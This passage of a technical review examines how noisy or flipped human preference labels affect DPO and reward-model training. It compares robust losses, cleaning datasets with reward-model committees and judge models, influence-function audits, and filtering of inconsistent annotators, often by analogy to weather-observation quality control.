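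When flips were spread at random over all pairs, neither the flip likelihood nor rDPO improved the direction much. They mainly corrected the size of the score differences, which flips make too small. When there were no flips, both losses increased the overall error, from 0.162 with ordinary training to 0.311 with the flip likelihood and 0.445 with rDPO.

Luo and colleagues also trained a small, 1.5-billion-parameter language model on about 20,000 preference pairs, after reversing some of the labels at random. They gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate. They did not test the flip likelihood here, but included two newer methods that assess each label separately. One is their own, RW-DPO, which gives every label a reliability weight and reduces it when the model strongly disagrees with the label. The other, *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), treats each label as a blend of correct, reversed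 and tied, depending on how far the model agrees with it. A reward model then compared the trained models' answers with those of a model trained by DPO on the original labels, so a score of 50% means equally good.

| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
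| RW-DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

cDPO did worse than doing nothing. Flipped labels already push the model's predictions towards 50%, and cDPO pushes them further in the same direction.

The two newer methods did well, but probably not because they were good at finding the wrong labels. They also beat DPO when nobody had flipped any labels, with scores of 53.8% and 52.8%, though the original labels may contain mistakes of their own. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped labels no more often than chance. RW-DPO did better than chance, but it flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11–13% of the correct ones. With 10% of labels flipped, about three quarters of the labels it flagged were correct. It only reduced their weight, so these mistakes did less harm than deleting the labels would have.

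Cho and colleagues report better detection in their own tests. With 20% of labels corrupted, a corrupted label received a higher flip score than an uncorrupted one about 73% of the time. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO's average win rate against ordinary DPO was 60.5%, compared with 55.5% for the next best method.

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on any such method when each pair has only one annotation. If a flip and a correct label are equally likely beforehand, even a perfect model will misjudge a fraction 1/(1 + e^|z|) of them. To identify every flip in a large dataset, z must grow with the logarithm of the number of labels. For 20,000 labels, z must be about 10, which means the model must be rightly 99.995% sure about every pair. Real preferences are rarely that clear. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026)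 points out that a correct but difficult comparison can also have a high loss. Trimming the labels with the highest loss would therefore remove some correct labels too.

One way to use more evidence is to let the flip rate vary between pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) describes a loss that does this. At an estimated flip rate of 50%, 1 − 2ε is zero and the label has no effect on training. Above 50%, the loss trains the model to prefer the response the annotator rejected. This works only if the estimates are good, since a correct label with an estimated flip rate above 50% would also be reversed.

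### When the model judges its own labels

DPO starts with the trained model identical to the reference model, so z is zero for every pair and no label looks suspicious. The model's predictions are then learned from the same labels they are used to check. If the model learns something wrong early on, a loss that ignores labels contradicted by the model will leave the error uncorrected.

Both newer methods therefore begin with ordinary DPO and correct labels only later. When Cho and colleagues removed this warm-up, together with a rule that limits uncertain corrections, the average win rate on four benchmarks fell from 59.0% to 48.9%, slightly worse than DPO. As a similar precaution, ECMWF long made a first fit to the observations before down-weighting outliers. Recent versions of its system apply the weights from the start, but they already have a forecast to compare the observations with.

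A warm-up doesn't protect against labels that share a bias. Suppose a developer continues to train an existing reward model, and one contractor supplies all the labels on a narrow topic. The contractor always prefers the longer answer, while the model scores the shorter one much higher, with z at −6. Under the flip likelihood, each label has a pull of only 0.02, but 1,000 of them together have about as much pull as 20 strongly contradicted labels under the ordinary loss, and no other labels on the topic counteract them. As the labels shift the model toward longer answers, the pull of each label rises to 0.12 at a z of −4 and 0.43 at −2. The Antarctic station's influence grew in the same way.

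A different loss function won't fix this, because it still treats each label separately. Järvinen and colleagues' joint decision suggests that the developer should judge all of the contractor's labels on the topic together. If the contractor's only fault is a preference for length, the developer could estimate that bias and subtract it, as ECMWF does for pressure, and keep the labels' information about accuracy or tone.

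*On the use of a Huber norm* explains that researchers discovered the false low over Antarctica only because they could compare their analysis with a control analysis made without the new method. To find a similar problem, a developer could train a second model without the contractor's labels and look for topics on which the two models disagree.

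## Cleaning preference datasets with reward models and judge models

Some developers already use something close to a background check for preference labels: they remove or reverse any label that contradicts a reward model or judge model. In the main benchmark of these methods, the best method improved the trained model on all four datasets, but more than half of all the results were worse than without cleaning. When people have checked labels that algorithms flagged, only about half were wrong.

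### Where the background comes from

The simplest background model is a reward model trained on the labels being screened. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same labels from Anthropic-HH, each in a different order. Crowd workers had produced these labels by chatting with language models and picking the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. For each pair of replies, the researchers subtracted the rejected reply's score from the chosen reply's score and averaged the difference across the ten models. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, which means the rejected reply scored higher on average even though the models had been trained on these labels.

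Wang and colleagues then sorted a validation set by average gap and had GPT-4 choose the better response in each pair. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest gaps, 54.4% of those with gaps near zero and 95.6% of the 500 with the highest. The researchers also trained a new reward model on each tenth of the training data. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing, and reversing those labels before training improved the results. But the researchers scored the new models on validation labels that GPT-4 had cleaned, so the experiments mainly show that the ten models and GPT-4 disagree with the same labels.

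This kind of check is too lenient because the background has already absorbed part of each error. In the earlier thermometer example, the faulty reading is 21 degrees below the forecast made before it arrived, but only 10.5 degrees below the analysis that includes it. One label among 160,800 has far less influence than that reading. But if many annotators make the same mistake, all ten models can learn it, and the spread between them won't reveal it.

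Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, instead used eight public reward models to check the labels in Anthropic-HH, though at least one of the models had been trained on that dataset. All eight disagreed with 7.1% of the labels, and between five and seven disagreed with another 18.7%. All eight agreed with only 37.1%.

A committee is useful to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Suppose each of six models is wrong about 20% of pairs. If their errors are independent, four or more will be wrong together on only 1.7% of pairs, compared with 20% if they always make the same errors. *Clean First, Align Later* uses a committee of six models. Three of them start from the same language model, Google's Gemma 2 27B, so the errors of those three are probably correlated.

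The third option is a single judge model. In the same benchmark, GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 10, and the method flagged a label if the rejected response scored higher than the chosen one. Checking all of Anthropic-HH this way cost about $350. The prompt included "level of detail" as a criterion, so the method could flag a correct label when an annotator rightly preferred a short answer.

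### The PrefCleanBench results

*Clean First, Align Later* compares 13 cleaning methods in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. Eight flag pairs using a reward gap, a committee or a judge, then either remove those pairs or flip their labels. The other five use measures of the text, such as how many topic tags a tagging model gives each prompt.

The researchers cleaned four datasets. Anthropic-HH is the largest, with 160,800 training pairs. PKU-SafeRLHF has 72,996, with prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. UltraFeedback has 54,825, with labels based on GPT-4's scores. HelpSteer2 has 8,677, with labels from crowd workers. They trained Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, on each version of each dataset, first to imitate the chosen responses and then with DPO. A reward model from outside the committee scored the trained models' answers, with higher scores meaning better answers.

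| Method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
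| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Judge model, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Judge model, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Keep the 6,000 prompts with most tags | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Of the 13 methods, only removal after a majority vote raised the score on every dataset. Across all methods and datasets, 22 of the 52 results beat training without cleaning. Five methods had both a removing version and a flipping version. The removing versions beat training without cleaning in 13 of 20 cases, and the flipping versions in only 3 of 20.

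A higher score doesn't prove that a method found wrong labels. Keeping the 6,000 prompts with the most tags discards 96% of Anthropic-HH without looking at the labels, yet it scored higher there than removing pairs by reward gap or by judge. None of the 13 methods removes pairs at random, which would have shown how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right pairs to remove.

The results for the unanimous vote are hard to explain. Removing the pairs it flagged from PKU-SafeRLHF cut the score from 6.32 to 3.27, while removing the pairs flagged by the majority vote raised it to 8.48. The unanimous vote flags only a subset of the labels that the majority vote flags, so it should be the more cautious option. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and its tables give no margins of error.

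The researchers also tried majority-vote removal with seven other training algorithms and four other base models. With Llama3-8B, it raised the score in 30 of 32 combinations of algorithm and dataset, counting DPO. The larger exception was the CPO algorithm on HelpSteer2, where the score fell from 6.92 to 4.31. With the other base models, it always helped on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, but it helped in only three of eight cases on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. The weaker results on HelpSteer2, by far the smallest dataset, resemble Sakov and Sandery's finding that the background check is safest where data are plentiful. UltraFeedback is not small, but its labels may have had fewer of the faults that the committee can find.

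### How much to remove

A reward gap has no natural cut-off, so the researchers tried removing the 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of pairs with the lowest gaps. They used the best of the four results in the main comparison, which makes this method look slightly better than it is. The full scores were as follows.

| Share removed | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
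| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| 10% | 6.14 | 3.99 | 6.00 | 5.66 |
| 20% | 5.93 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| 30% | 6.33 | 3.84 | 5.88 | 6.40 |
| 40% | 6.06 | 3.73 | 5.87 | 6.54 |

The paper puts the best cleaning rate between 20% and 30%, close to the estimated share of wrong labels in Anthropic-HH. These scores only weakly support that range. Six of the 16 were better than the score without cleaning, and on UltraFeedback every further cut made the model worse. On HelpSteer2, the score jumped from 5.66 to 6.53 when the cleaning rate rose from 10% to 20%. Such a large jump from a difference of fewer than 900 pairs suggests that scores vary a good deal between training runs.

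GPT-4o's comparisons look more favourable. With 40% of UltraFeedback removed, GPT-4o rated the new model's answers at least as good as the original model's on 62% of prompts. But this figure includes ties, so a model no better than the original could easily score above 50%.

A removal rate higher than the error rate also guarantees false rejections. If 25% of the labels are wrong and the developer removes 40% of all labels, at least 15 of every 40 removed labels are correct, even if the method ranks every wrong label below every correct one.

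### What the committee flagged

The researchers read 50 pairs from HelpSteer2 that majority voting had flagged for removal and 50 that it had kept. The kept pairs tended to have clear instructions or specific questions. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Language models usually answer these with generic or invented text. Some of the flagged labels were correct, but the paper doesn't give a number.

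The committee therefore worked partly as a filter for bad prompts. Removing a pair of poor answers can help regardless of which one was labeled the winner, but flipping the label still leaves a poor answer as the winner.

The researchers also looked at 100 pairs from Anthropic-HH on which the committee and GPT-4o disagreed. Most had two responses of similar quality, often both harmful. The paper argues that a single judge keeps such a pair about half the time by chance, while a committee splits its votes and is more likely to remove it. That explanation is incomplete, because if the six votes were independent coin tosses, four or more would go against the label only 34% of the time, and the committee would remove fewer of these pairs than the single judge.

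### Scores from similar models

GPT-4o both cleaned the data and compared the trained models' answers, with the same prompt for both. This doesn't seem to have helped the judge method much, since GPT-4o preferred the results of majority-vote removal on three of the four datasets.

The reward scores are a bigger concern. The scoring model comes from the same public leaderboard as the committee, and reward models tend to share biases, such as the preference for jargon described earlier. If the committee removes pairs in which people rightly chose a plain answer over an elaborate one, the trained model will write more elaborately, and a scoring model with the same bias will give it higher scores. Similarly, a forecast that missed the storm Martin would have looked accurate when compared with an analysis that had rejected the storm's pressure readings.

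Two other scoring models gave broadly similar rankings, though one is from the same family as a committee member. That model scored majority-vote removal very slightly below no cleaning on UltraFeedback. The researchers compared GPT-4o's verdicts with people's on 50 prompts from Anthropic-HH and reported significant agreement. This makes the result for that dataset more credible, but they didn't run the check on the other three datasets.

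Accuracy on held-out labels can also be misleading. Yeh and colleagues report that a model trained on the original Anthropic-HH predicted 72% of the labels in the original test set, while a model trained on their cleaned version predicted 83% of the labels in the cleaned test set. Cleaning a test set makes its labels easier to predict, even if the removed labels were correct.

*Clean First, Align Later* acknowledges that its results cannot show how many correct labels each method removed, because nobody knows which labels are correct. The only way to estimate this number is to have people review what the methods flagged.

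### People who checked the flagged labels

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), the best-known study of this kind, searched ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio for errors in ordinary classification labels. According to *labeling errors everywhere*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, the method flags a label if a model predicts a different class and is more confident than it usually is when predicting that class. Each class therefore has its own limit, much as a weather centre sets a separate limit for each type of observation.

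Crowd workers then reviewed the flagged labels and found that, on average, 51% were wrong. Deleting everything the rule flagged would have removed almost as many good labels as bad ones. At least 3.3% of all the labels were wrong, by the study's estimate.

For preference labels, the clearest figures come from Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. They looked for annotators' bias towards long answers and towards flattery in the part of Anthropic-HH that concerns helpfulness. Their method needs a small validation set of trusted labels, for example pairs in which a concise answer deserved to win. It estimates how much the loss on that set would rise if one training label had slightly more weight:

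influence = −gvᵀ H⁻¹ gi.

Here gv is the gradient of the loss on the trusted set, gi is the gradient of the loss on the label under test, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A large positive value means the label pulls the reward model away from the trusted judgements.

For each bias, the researchers took the 100 most suspicious of 15,000 labels and another 100 at random. Four people, including two of the researchers, chose the better response in each pair without seeing the original label.

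| Sample | Label wrong | Label correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length bias, flagged | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Length bias, random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Flattery bias, flagged | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Flattery bias, random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

More than a third of the flagged labels were correct, even though these were the most suspicious 0.7% of the data. A developer who removes 20% or 30% of a dataset will also remove many less suspicious labels, and a larger share of those are probably correct. But the 38 correct labels that were flagged are a tiny part of the roughly 10,000 correct ones in the training set, so a method can be wrong about many of the labels it flags and still do little damage if it flags few.

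The figures are also uncertain. People judged 13% of labels wrong in one random sample and 33% in the other, a difference too large to be due to chance alone. Some of the labels judged wrong probably reflect honest disagreement.

Min and colleagues also tested how much the method depends on the trusted set, using labels they had deliberately flipped to favour long answers. The score was the chance that the method ranked a flipped label as more suspicious than an unflipped one, so guessing would score 0.5. The method scored 0.80 with trusted pairs from Anthropic-HH in which the concise answer won, and 0.62 with pairs from HelpSteer2 in which the shorter answer won. The score fell to 0.20 when the longer answer won in the trusted pairs, which shows that a check against a biased background can be worse than no check, because it mostly flags the correct labels.

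Yeh and colleagues had three people relabel 40 pairs from each of four groups, sorted by how many of the committee's eight models agreed with the original label. The people could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad. They supported the original label more often when more of the models agreed with it. In one pair where all eight models disagreed with the label, a user had asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the annotator had preferred an answer that suggested asking the dog over one that recommended a bed and toys. Among the labels that both the three people and all eight models disagreed with, Yeh and colleagues classed only 64% as clear mistakes. The rest involved matters of taste, different standards or two bad answers.

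Flags seem more reliable when there is a definite right answer. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) audits two datasets of English sentences translated into formal logic, and reports that language models rarely flagged a correct translation. It still recommends testing this on a small sample before using a new model or dataset. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used an independent reward model to check several preference datasets, and suggests that code is easier to judge than other text because missing features and syntax errors stand out.

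For ordinary preferences, Yeh and colleagues suggest returning a label to its annotator if every model contradicts it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which relabelled a set of human-verified pairs in several ways, offers some evidence for combining people and models. A language model agreed with the verified labels more often under human guidance than alone. When it was also given examples retrieved for each case, it agreed with them more often than human annotation alone did.

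### When flipping works

Flipping flagged labels requires a more accurate method than removing them. Suppose that of 100 flagged labels, w are wrong and c are correct. Keeping them all adds c − w to the number of correct labels minus the number of wrong ones in the dataset. Removing them adds nothing, and flipping them adds w − c. For the labels that Min and colleagues flagged for length bias, keeping gives −9 and flipping gives +9. For the random sample from the same data, flipping would give −56.

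By this count, removing flagged labels is never the best option. The developer should flip them if most are wrong and keep them if most are correct. Some experiments on Anthropic-HH fit this. Yeh and colleagues flipped the labels that fewer than half of their committee agreed with and got an average score of 7.40, compared with 7.14 when they removed those labels and 5.30 with the original data. *RLTHF* (2025) reports that flipping the labels that a model contradicted, 25% of those in Anthropic-HH and 20% of those in a dataset of summaries, improved the results of DPO on both datasets. In PrefCleanBench, however, removing these labels from Anthropic-HH did slightly better than flipping them.

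The count leaves out pairs in which neither response is good, which it makes sense to remove. Yeh and colleagues combined flipping with removal. They flipped labels that all eight models contradicted, removed pairs about harmlessness that only one to three models supported, and kept everything else. This scored 7.32, slightly less than flipping every label that most of the models contradicted. They prefer the combined method because it keeps pairs on which people's tastes differ, a benefit that a reward model's score wouldn't measure.

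Bad pairs could explain why removal helped so much on PKU-SafeRLHF, but not why flipping was so harmful. Flipping should have helped if most of the flagged labels were wrong, and removal should not have raised the score from 6.32 to 8.48 if most were correct. Removal after a unanimous vote also gave a score near 3.2, so some of the training runs on this dataset may have been unstable.

### Weak answers and close calls

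Some filters use a reward model without checking whether the label is right. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) removes pairs whose chosen response is poor. Before each pass through the data, the model in training generates its own answer to every prompt. If a reward model scores this answer above the chosen response, the method permanently drops the pair.

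Morimura and colleagues reason that DPO makes the chosen response more likely whatever its quality, so a weak chosen response takes probability away from better ones. They consider the opposite error, a good response marked as rejected, less serious because the model has many other good answers available. They found that the filter improved DPO in experiments on small models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

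The background here improves during training, so the standard rises with each pass, and a pair that correctly prefers one mediocre answer to another will eventually fail the check. A pair can also fail by chance, because each comparison uses only one generated answer. If that answer has a 20% chance of outscoring the chosen response on each pass, the pair has only a 33% chance of surviving five passes.

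Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, remove pairs with a small reward gap in either direction. They had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs from Anthropic-HH 12 times each. In the fifth of the data with the largest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times on more than half the pairs, and 83% of its choices matched the original labels. In the fifth with the smallest gaps, it gave the same verdict every time on fewer than 40%.

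This is almost the reverse of a background check. It keeps a label that strongly contradicts the reward model, because the gap is large, and removes the pairs on which the model has no firm prediction. The argument for removing them is that a single label is weak evidence about a close call. Lin and colleagues calculate that, for an evenly balanced pair, estimating the split to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence would take 97 annotations. But a single station's reading is also weak evidence, and forecasters keep it because many such readings together are informative. Close calls could also help a developer notice that the reward model is wrong about a whole type of task, as in the adaptive check suggested earlier.

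### Facts newer than the judge

A judge model may also reject correct answers about events after its training ended, as in the earlier election example.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related problem in *Judging Against the Reference*. They gave 13 judge models a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. They then replaced the reference with a false answer that the judge itself would not have given. The judge still had to accept candidates that matched the reference and reject those that didn't.

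GPT-4o's accuracy in judging answers to science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the reference answer was swapped for an unrelated one of the same general type. A judge that rejected every candidate would have scored 50%. Across the 13 judges, accuracy fell especially steeply for candidates that matched the swapped reference, so the judges were often rejecting answers they should have accepted. When the swapped reference matched a judge's own answer, its accuracy hardly changed. Neither detailed instructions nor step-by-step reasoning prompts solved the problem.

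The swapped answers were false, so the experiment doesn't measure how often judges reject true news. A real election produces a believable new answer, so the tests with plausible swaps are a better guide. On FreshQA, which includes questions about facts that change over time, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 89.6% with plausible swaps. If all the additional errors were rejections of matching answers, GPT-4o wrongly rejected about an additional 17% of them.

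Newer judges did much better. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on each of the four datasets, even with unrelated answers. Training a model to reason also helped. The ordinary version of Qwen3-30B lost 49 points on the science questions, and the reasoning version lost 14. A developer with a recent judge could therefore supply current facts with each pair and expect the judge to use them. A judge that is given only the two responses, as in PrefCleanBench, has no newer information to correct its old knowledge.

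A developer might instead exempt labels about anything after the judge's cutoff date, but that date is hard to establish. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that the end of a model's training data often differs considerably from its release date, and that many models have several partial cutoffs from different stages of training. A judge's training data may cover one event but not another from the same month. Wrong rejections would then increase gradually over several months, which is harder to spot than a sudden jump on one date.

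## Removing inconsistent annotators from feedback data

A developer can judge annotators rather than individual labels, and drop everything from an annotator who seems unreliable. Weather centres do much the same when they blacklist a station. This should be safer than screening single labels, because a person's record contains far more evidence than one label. However, annotators have opinions, unlike weather instruments, so dropping one can also remove a point of view from the data.

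*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) filtered out inconsistent annotators from ratings of how harmful requests to an AI assistant are. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on people's judgements.) Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues report that this changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests and moved mean ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They argue that many of the answers developers collect are not preferences at all. The details of the study suggest that the effect is smaller and that the filter may have removed some careful annotators.

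### How the study measured inconsistency

PRISM, the first of the study's two datasets, contains people's scores for chatbot answers, from 1 to 100. Some people scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which these scores differed by at least 15 points, with an average gap of 35, and sorted the cases by hand.

| Category | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
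|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no real preference to report | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference: an opinion formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact: the person misread the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement | 63, 85 |

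The researchers looked only at inconsistent cases, so these figures don't show how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset.

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people in the United States rated the harmfulness of 150 requests from 0 to 100. The requests ranged from benign to clearly harmful, but most fell in between, where people disagree. Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of similar requests. For three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons.

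One of these pairs concerned tampering with a nuclear reactor, and one person rated the two versions 100 and 0. But the average rating also differed by 15 points, so many annotators may have seen a real difference between them. A pair about reverse-engineering software is better evidence of unstable answers. The two versions had almost equal average ratings, yet 22% of the annotators rated them more than 30 points apart.

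The filter used a different measure. Three language models sorted the requests into themes, such as economic and financial stability. For each annotator, and each theme with at least five rated requests, the researchers calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / expected variance of equally large random sets of that person's ratings.

A ratio near 1 means ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated requests. The researchers interpret this as a sign of weak or absent preferences, but requests on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, and a careful person's ratings should reflect that. In an invented example, two annotators each rate four requests about weapons and four about money, listed from mildest to worst.

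| Annotator | Weapons | Money | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80, 80, 90, 90 | 20, 20, 30, 30 | 0.03 |
| Second | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 1.2 |

The first annotator hardly distinguishes a mild question about weapons from a dangerous one but gets an excellent ratio. The second ranks every request correctly but gets about the same ratio as someone who answers at random.

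### What the filter changed

Ghafouri and colleagues divided the annotators at the median ratio. The more consistent half gave harm ratings that were 13.19 points higher on average than the other half's. Dropping the less consistent half raises the average of the whole group by half that gap, about 6.6 points.

To test majority verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each request and set the threshold for "harmful" at 50. Compared with drawing from all the annotators, removing the inconsistent half changed 17 of 150 verdicts (11.3%), and removing the consistent half changed 11. The published 18.6% seems to be the sum of both results, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%.

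Some verdicts would also change if a developer removed half the people at random, and the simulation doesn't include that comparison. If 52 of 100 people call a request harmful, about a quarter of all possible groups of 50 will have a majority that disagrees. If 60 of 100 call it harmful, only about 1% will. PluriHarms deliberately includes many requests that divide people, so chance could account for several of the 17 changed verdicts.

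Annotators with higher inconsistency ratios tended to give lower average harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65), so removing them makes the data stricter. A model trained on the filtered data would probably refuse more borderline requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgements tend to be permissive. The invented example suggests another explanation, that people who treat whole topics as dangerous get both low ratios and high averages. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train a model on the filtered ratings, so their study doesn't show whether filtering would improve one.

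Removing annotators may be the wrong remedy even if the ratio does measure instability. In the study's statistical model, differences between themes accounted for about half of the unexplained variation in the ratio, and differences between annotators for about 11%. The annotators' averages formed a continuous range, with no separate group of bad annotators. A developer with these results would do better to review the themes that produce unstable ratings.

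### Answers produced by the question

Some support for the researchers' reading comes from opinion surveys. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers were often only weakly correlated. Many seemed to have no opinion and to answer out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Later experiments showed that people often construct a preference when asked for one, and that wording affects the result. For example, people make different choices when the same outcome is described as a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% mortality rate.

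Carelessness could produce similar data, but Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the PluriHarms annotators had all passed attention checks. The instability also varied by subject, which random clicking would not explain. On a pair of harmless questions about executives at the bank Goldman Sachs, only 5% of annotators gave ratings more than 30 points apart, compared with 22% and 24% on the two technical pairs.

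In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between unfamiliar texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. This suggests that many of the choices were weak, but it doesn't show that they were meaningless, because a person can choose sincerely and then forget which text they chose.

### Unusual but real views

Li and colleagues draw a very different conclusion from the PluriHarms ratings. They gave the language model GPT-4.1 100 of a person's ratings as examples and had it predict that person's other 50. The average error was 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 when the examples were group averages. If people had mostly made up their ratings on the spot, the examples would have been little help in predicting the rest. The ratings therefore do contain stable differences between people, although some of the improvement may come from learning who tends to use high numbers,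 and an error of nearly 20 points is consistent with a lot of instability.

The demographic traits Li and colleagues measured accounted for only about 2% of the variation in ratings, although people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings and more educated, male or liberal people gave lower ones. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits hardly predict inconsistency either, so their filter would be unlikely to exclude a particular demographic group. It would mostly exclude people who consider fewer requests harmful.

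Labels that go against the majority are often reasonable. In *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024), an expert reviewed minority labels in two datasets, including a dataset of sexist posts, and judged most of the disagreements valid. The pool of annotators also affects which views are in the minority. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) gives the example of older adults, whose views on ageing differ from those of the mostly younger people who do online annotation.

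Whether a developer should remove dissenters depends on what the annotators are meant to do. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to new cases, provide evidence about some fact, or have authority to decide as representatives of the public. If they are applying company policy or judging whether a statement is true, persistent disagreement is a reasonable sign of error. If they represent the public, the developer shouldn't expect them to agree, so agreement is the wrong test. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions. A developer could then screen annotators on factual accuracy but keep all their opinions about tone.

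### Separating carelessness from consistent disagreement

Agreement with the majority can't always distinguish a careless annotator from a careful one with different tastes. Suppose two groups of annotators prefer different responses on half of all pairs. A careful member of the smaller group will agree with the majority 50% of the time, as often as someone who clicks at random.

Asking the same question twice does separate them and doesn't require a background model. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, so that each person has at least 15 to 20 repeats. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. The table below is for 20 repeated pairs per annotator and a rule that drops anyone whose two answers match on 13 or fewer pairs.

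| Annotator | Chance of repeating an answer | Chance that the rule drops them |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | 50% | 94% |
| Careful, with clear preferences | 90% | 0.2% |
| Careful, with weak preferences | 62.5% | 67% |

The person in the last row chooses the same response 75% of the time on every pair, so two answers to the same pair match with probability 0.75² + 0.25². Ghafouri and colleagues say that training on a weak preference like this can be defensible, yet the rule would usually drop this annotator. The developer can avoid most such false rejections by repeating only pairs in which one response is clearly better. The test also misses consistent mistakes, so an annotator who has the instructions backwards or always interprets "helpful" as "detailed" will pass easily.

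*Users as Annotators* (2025) offers some evidence that screening for attention works. Keeping only the labels from attentive users raised the average reward of models trained with DPO by over 10%, even though it left less data. But the users were simulated, and a single reward model represented all the attentive ones. The experiment therefore couldn't show the main drawback of screening, which is that it can discard labels from attentive people with unusual views.

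In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) try to remove careless labels while keeping consistent disagreement. Their statistical model assumes each group of annotators has its own correct answer to each item. An annotator gives the group's answer with some probability, called competence, and otherwise answers without regard to it. The model estimates each annotator's competence and each group's answers together, so someone who disagrees with most annotators but agrees with others in the same group can still count as competent.

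In simulations with 150 annotators, a 20% minority and five labels per item, the competence estimates correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a standard model that assumes one correct answer for everybody. On real data, training classifiers on the cleaned labels improved their predictions of each group's judgements of politeness, but made no significant difference for offensiveness.

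Recovering a small group's answers takes many labels per item. For a group making up 30% of the annotators, five labels per item were enough to recover its answers with 92% accuracy, but a 10% group would have needed more than 15. With random assignment and five labels per item, 59% of items get no label from a 10% group. Preference data with one label per pair fall far short of these requirements.

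The method also requires knowing which group each annotator belongs to. *Voices in a Crowd* (2024) and *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead group annotators by how they label. This could find shared views that demographic categories miss, but fake accounts working together would also look like a group with its own view, so someone would still have to examine what each group prefers.

### Real preferences that one score can't express

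Representativeness error would remain even if the developer removed every careless annotator, because a single score can't represent both sides of the earlier 70–30 split between annotators who preferred brief answers and those who preferred thorough ones. If the developer drops the 30% as outliers, the model's predicted chance that a person prefers the brief answer rises from 70% towards 100%. The labels become more consistent, but the model predicts people's preferences less accurately.

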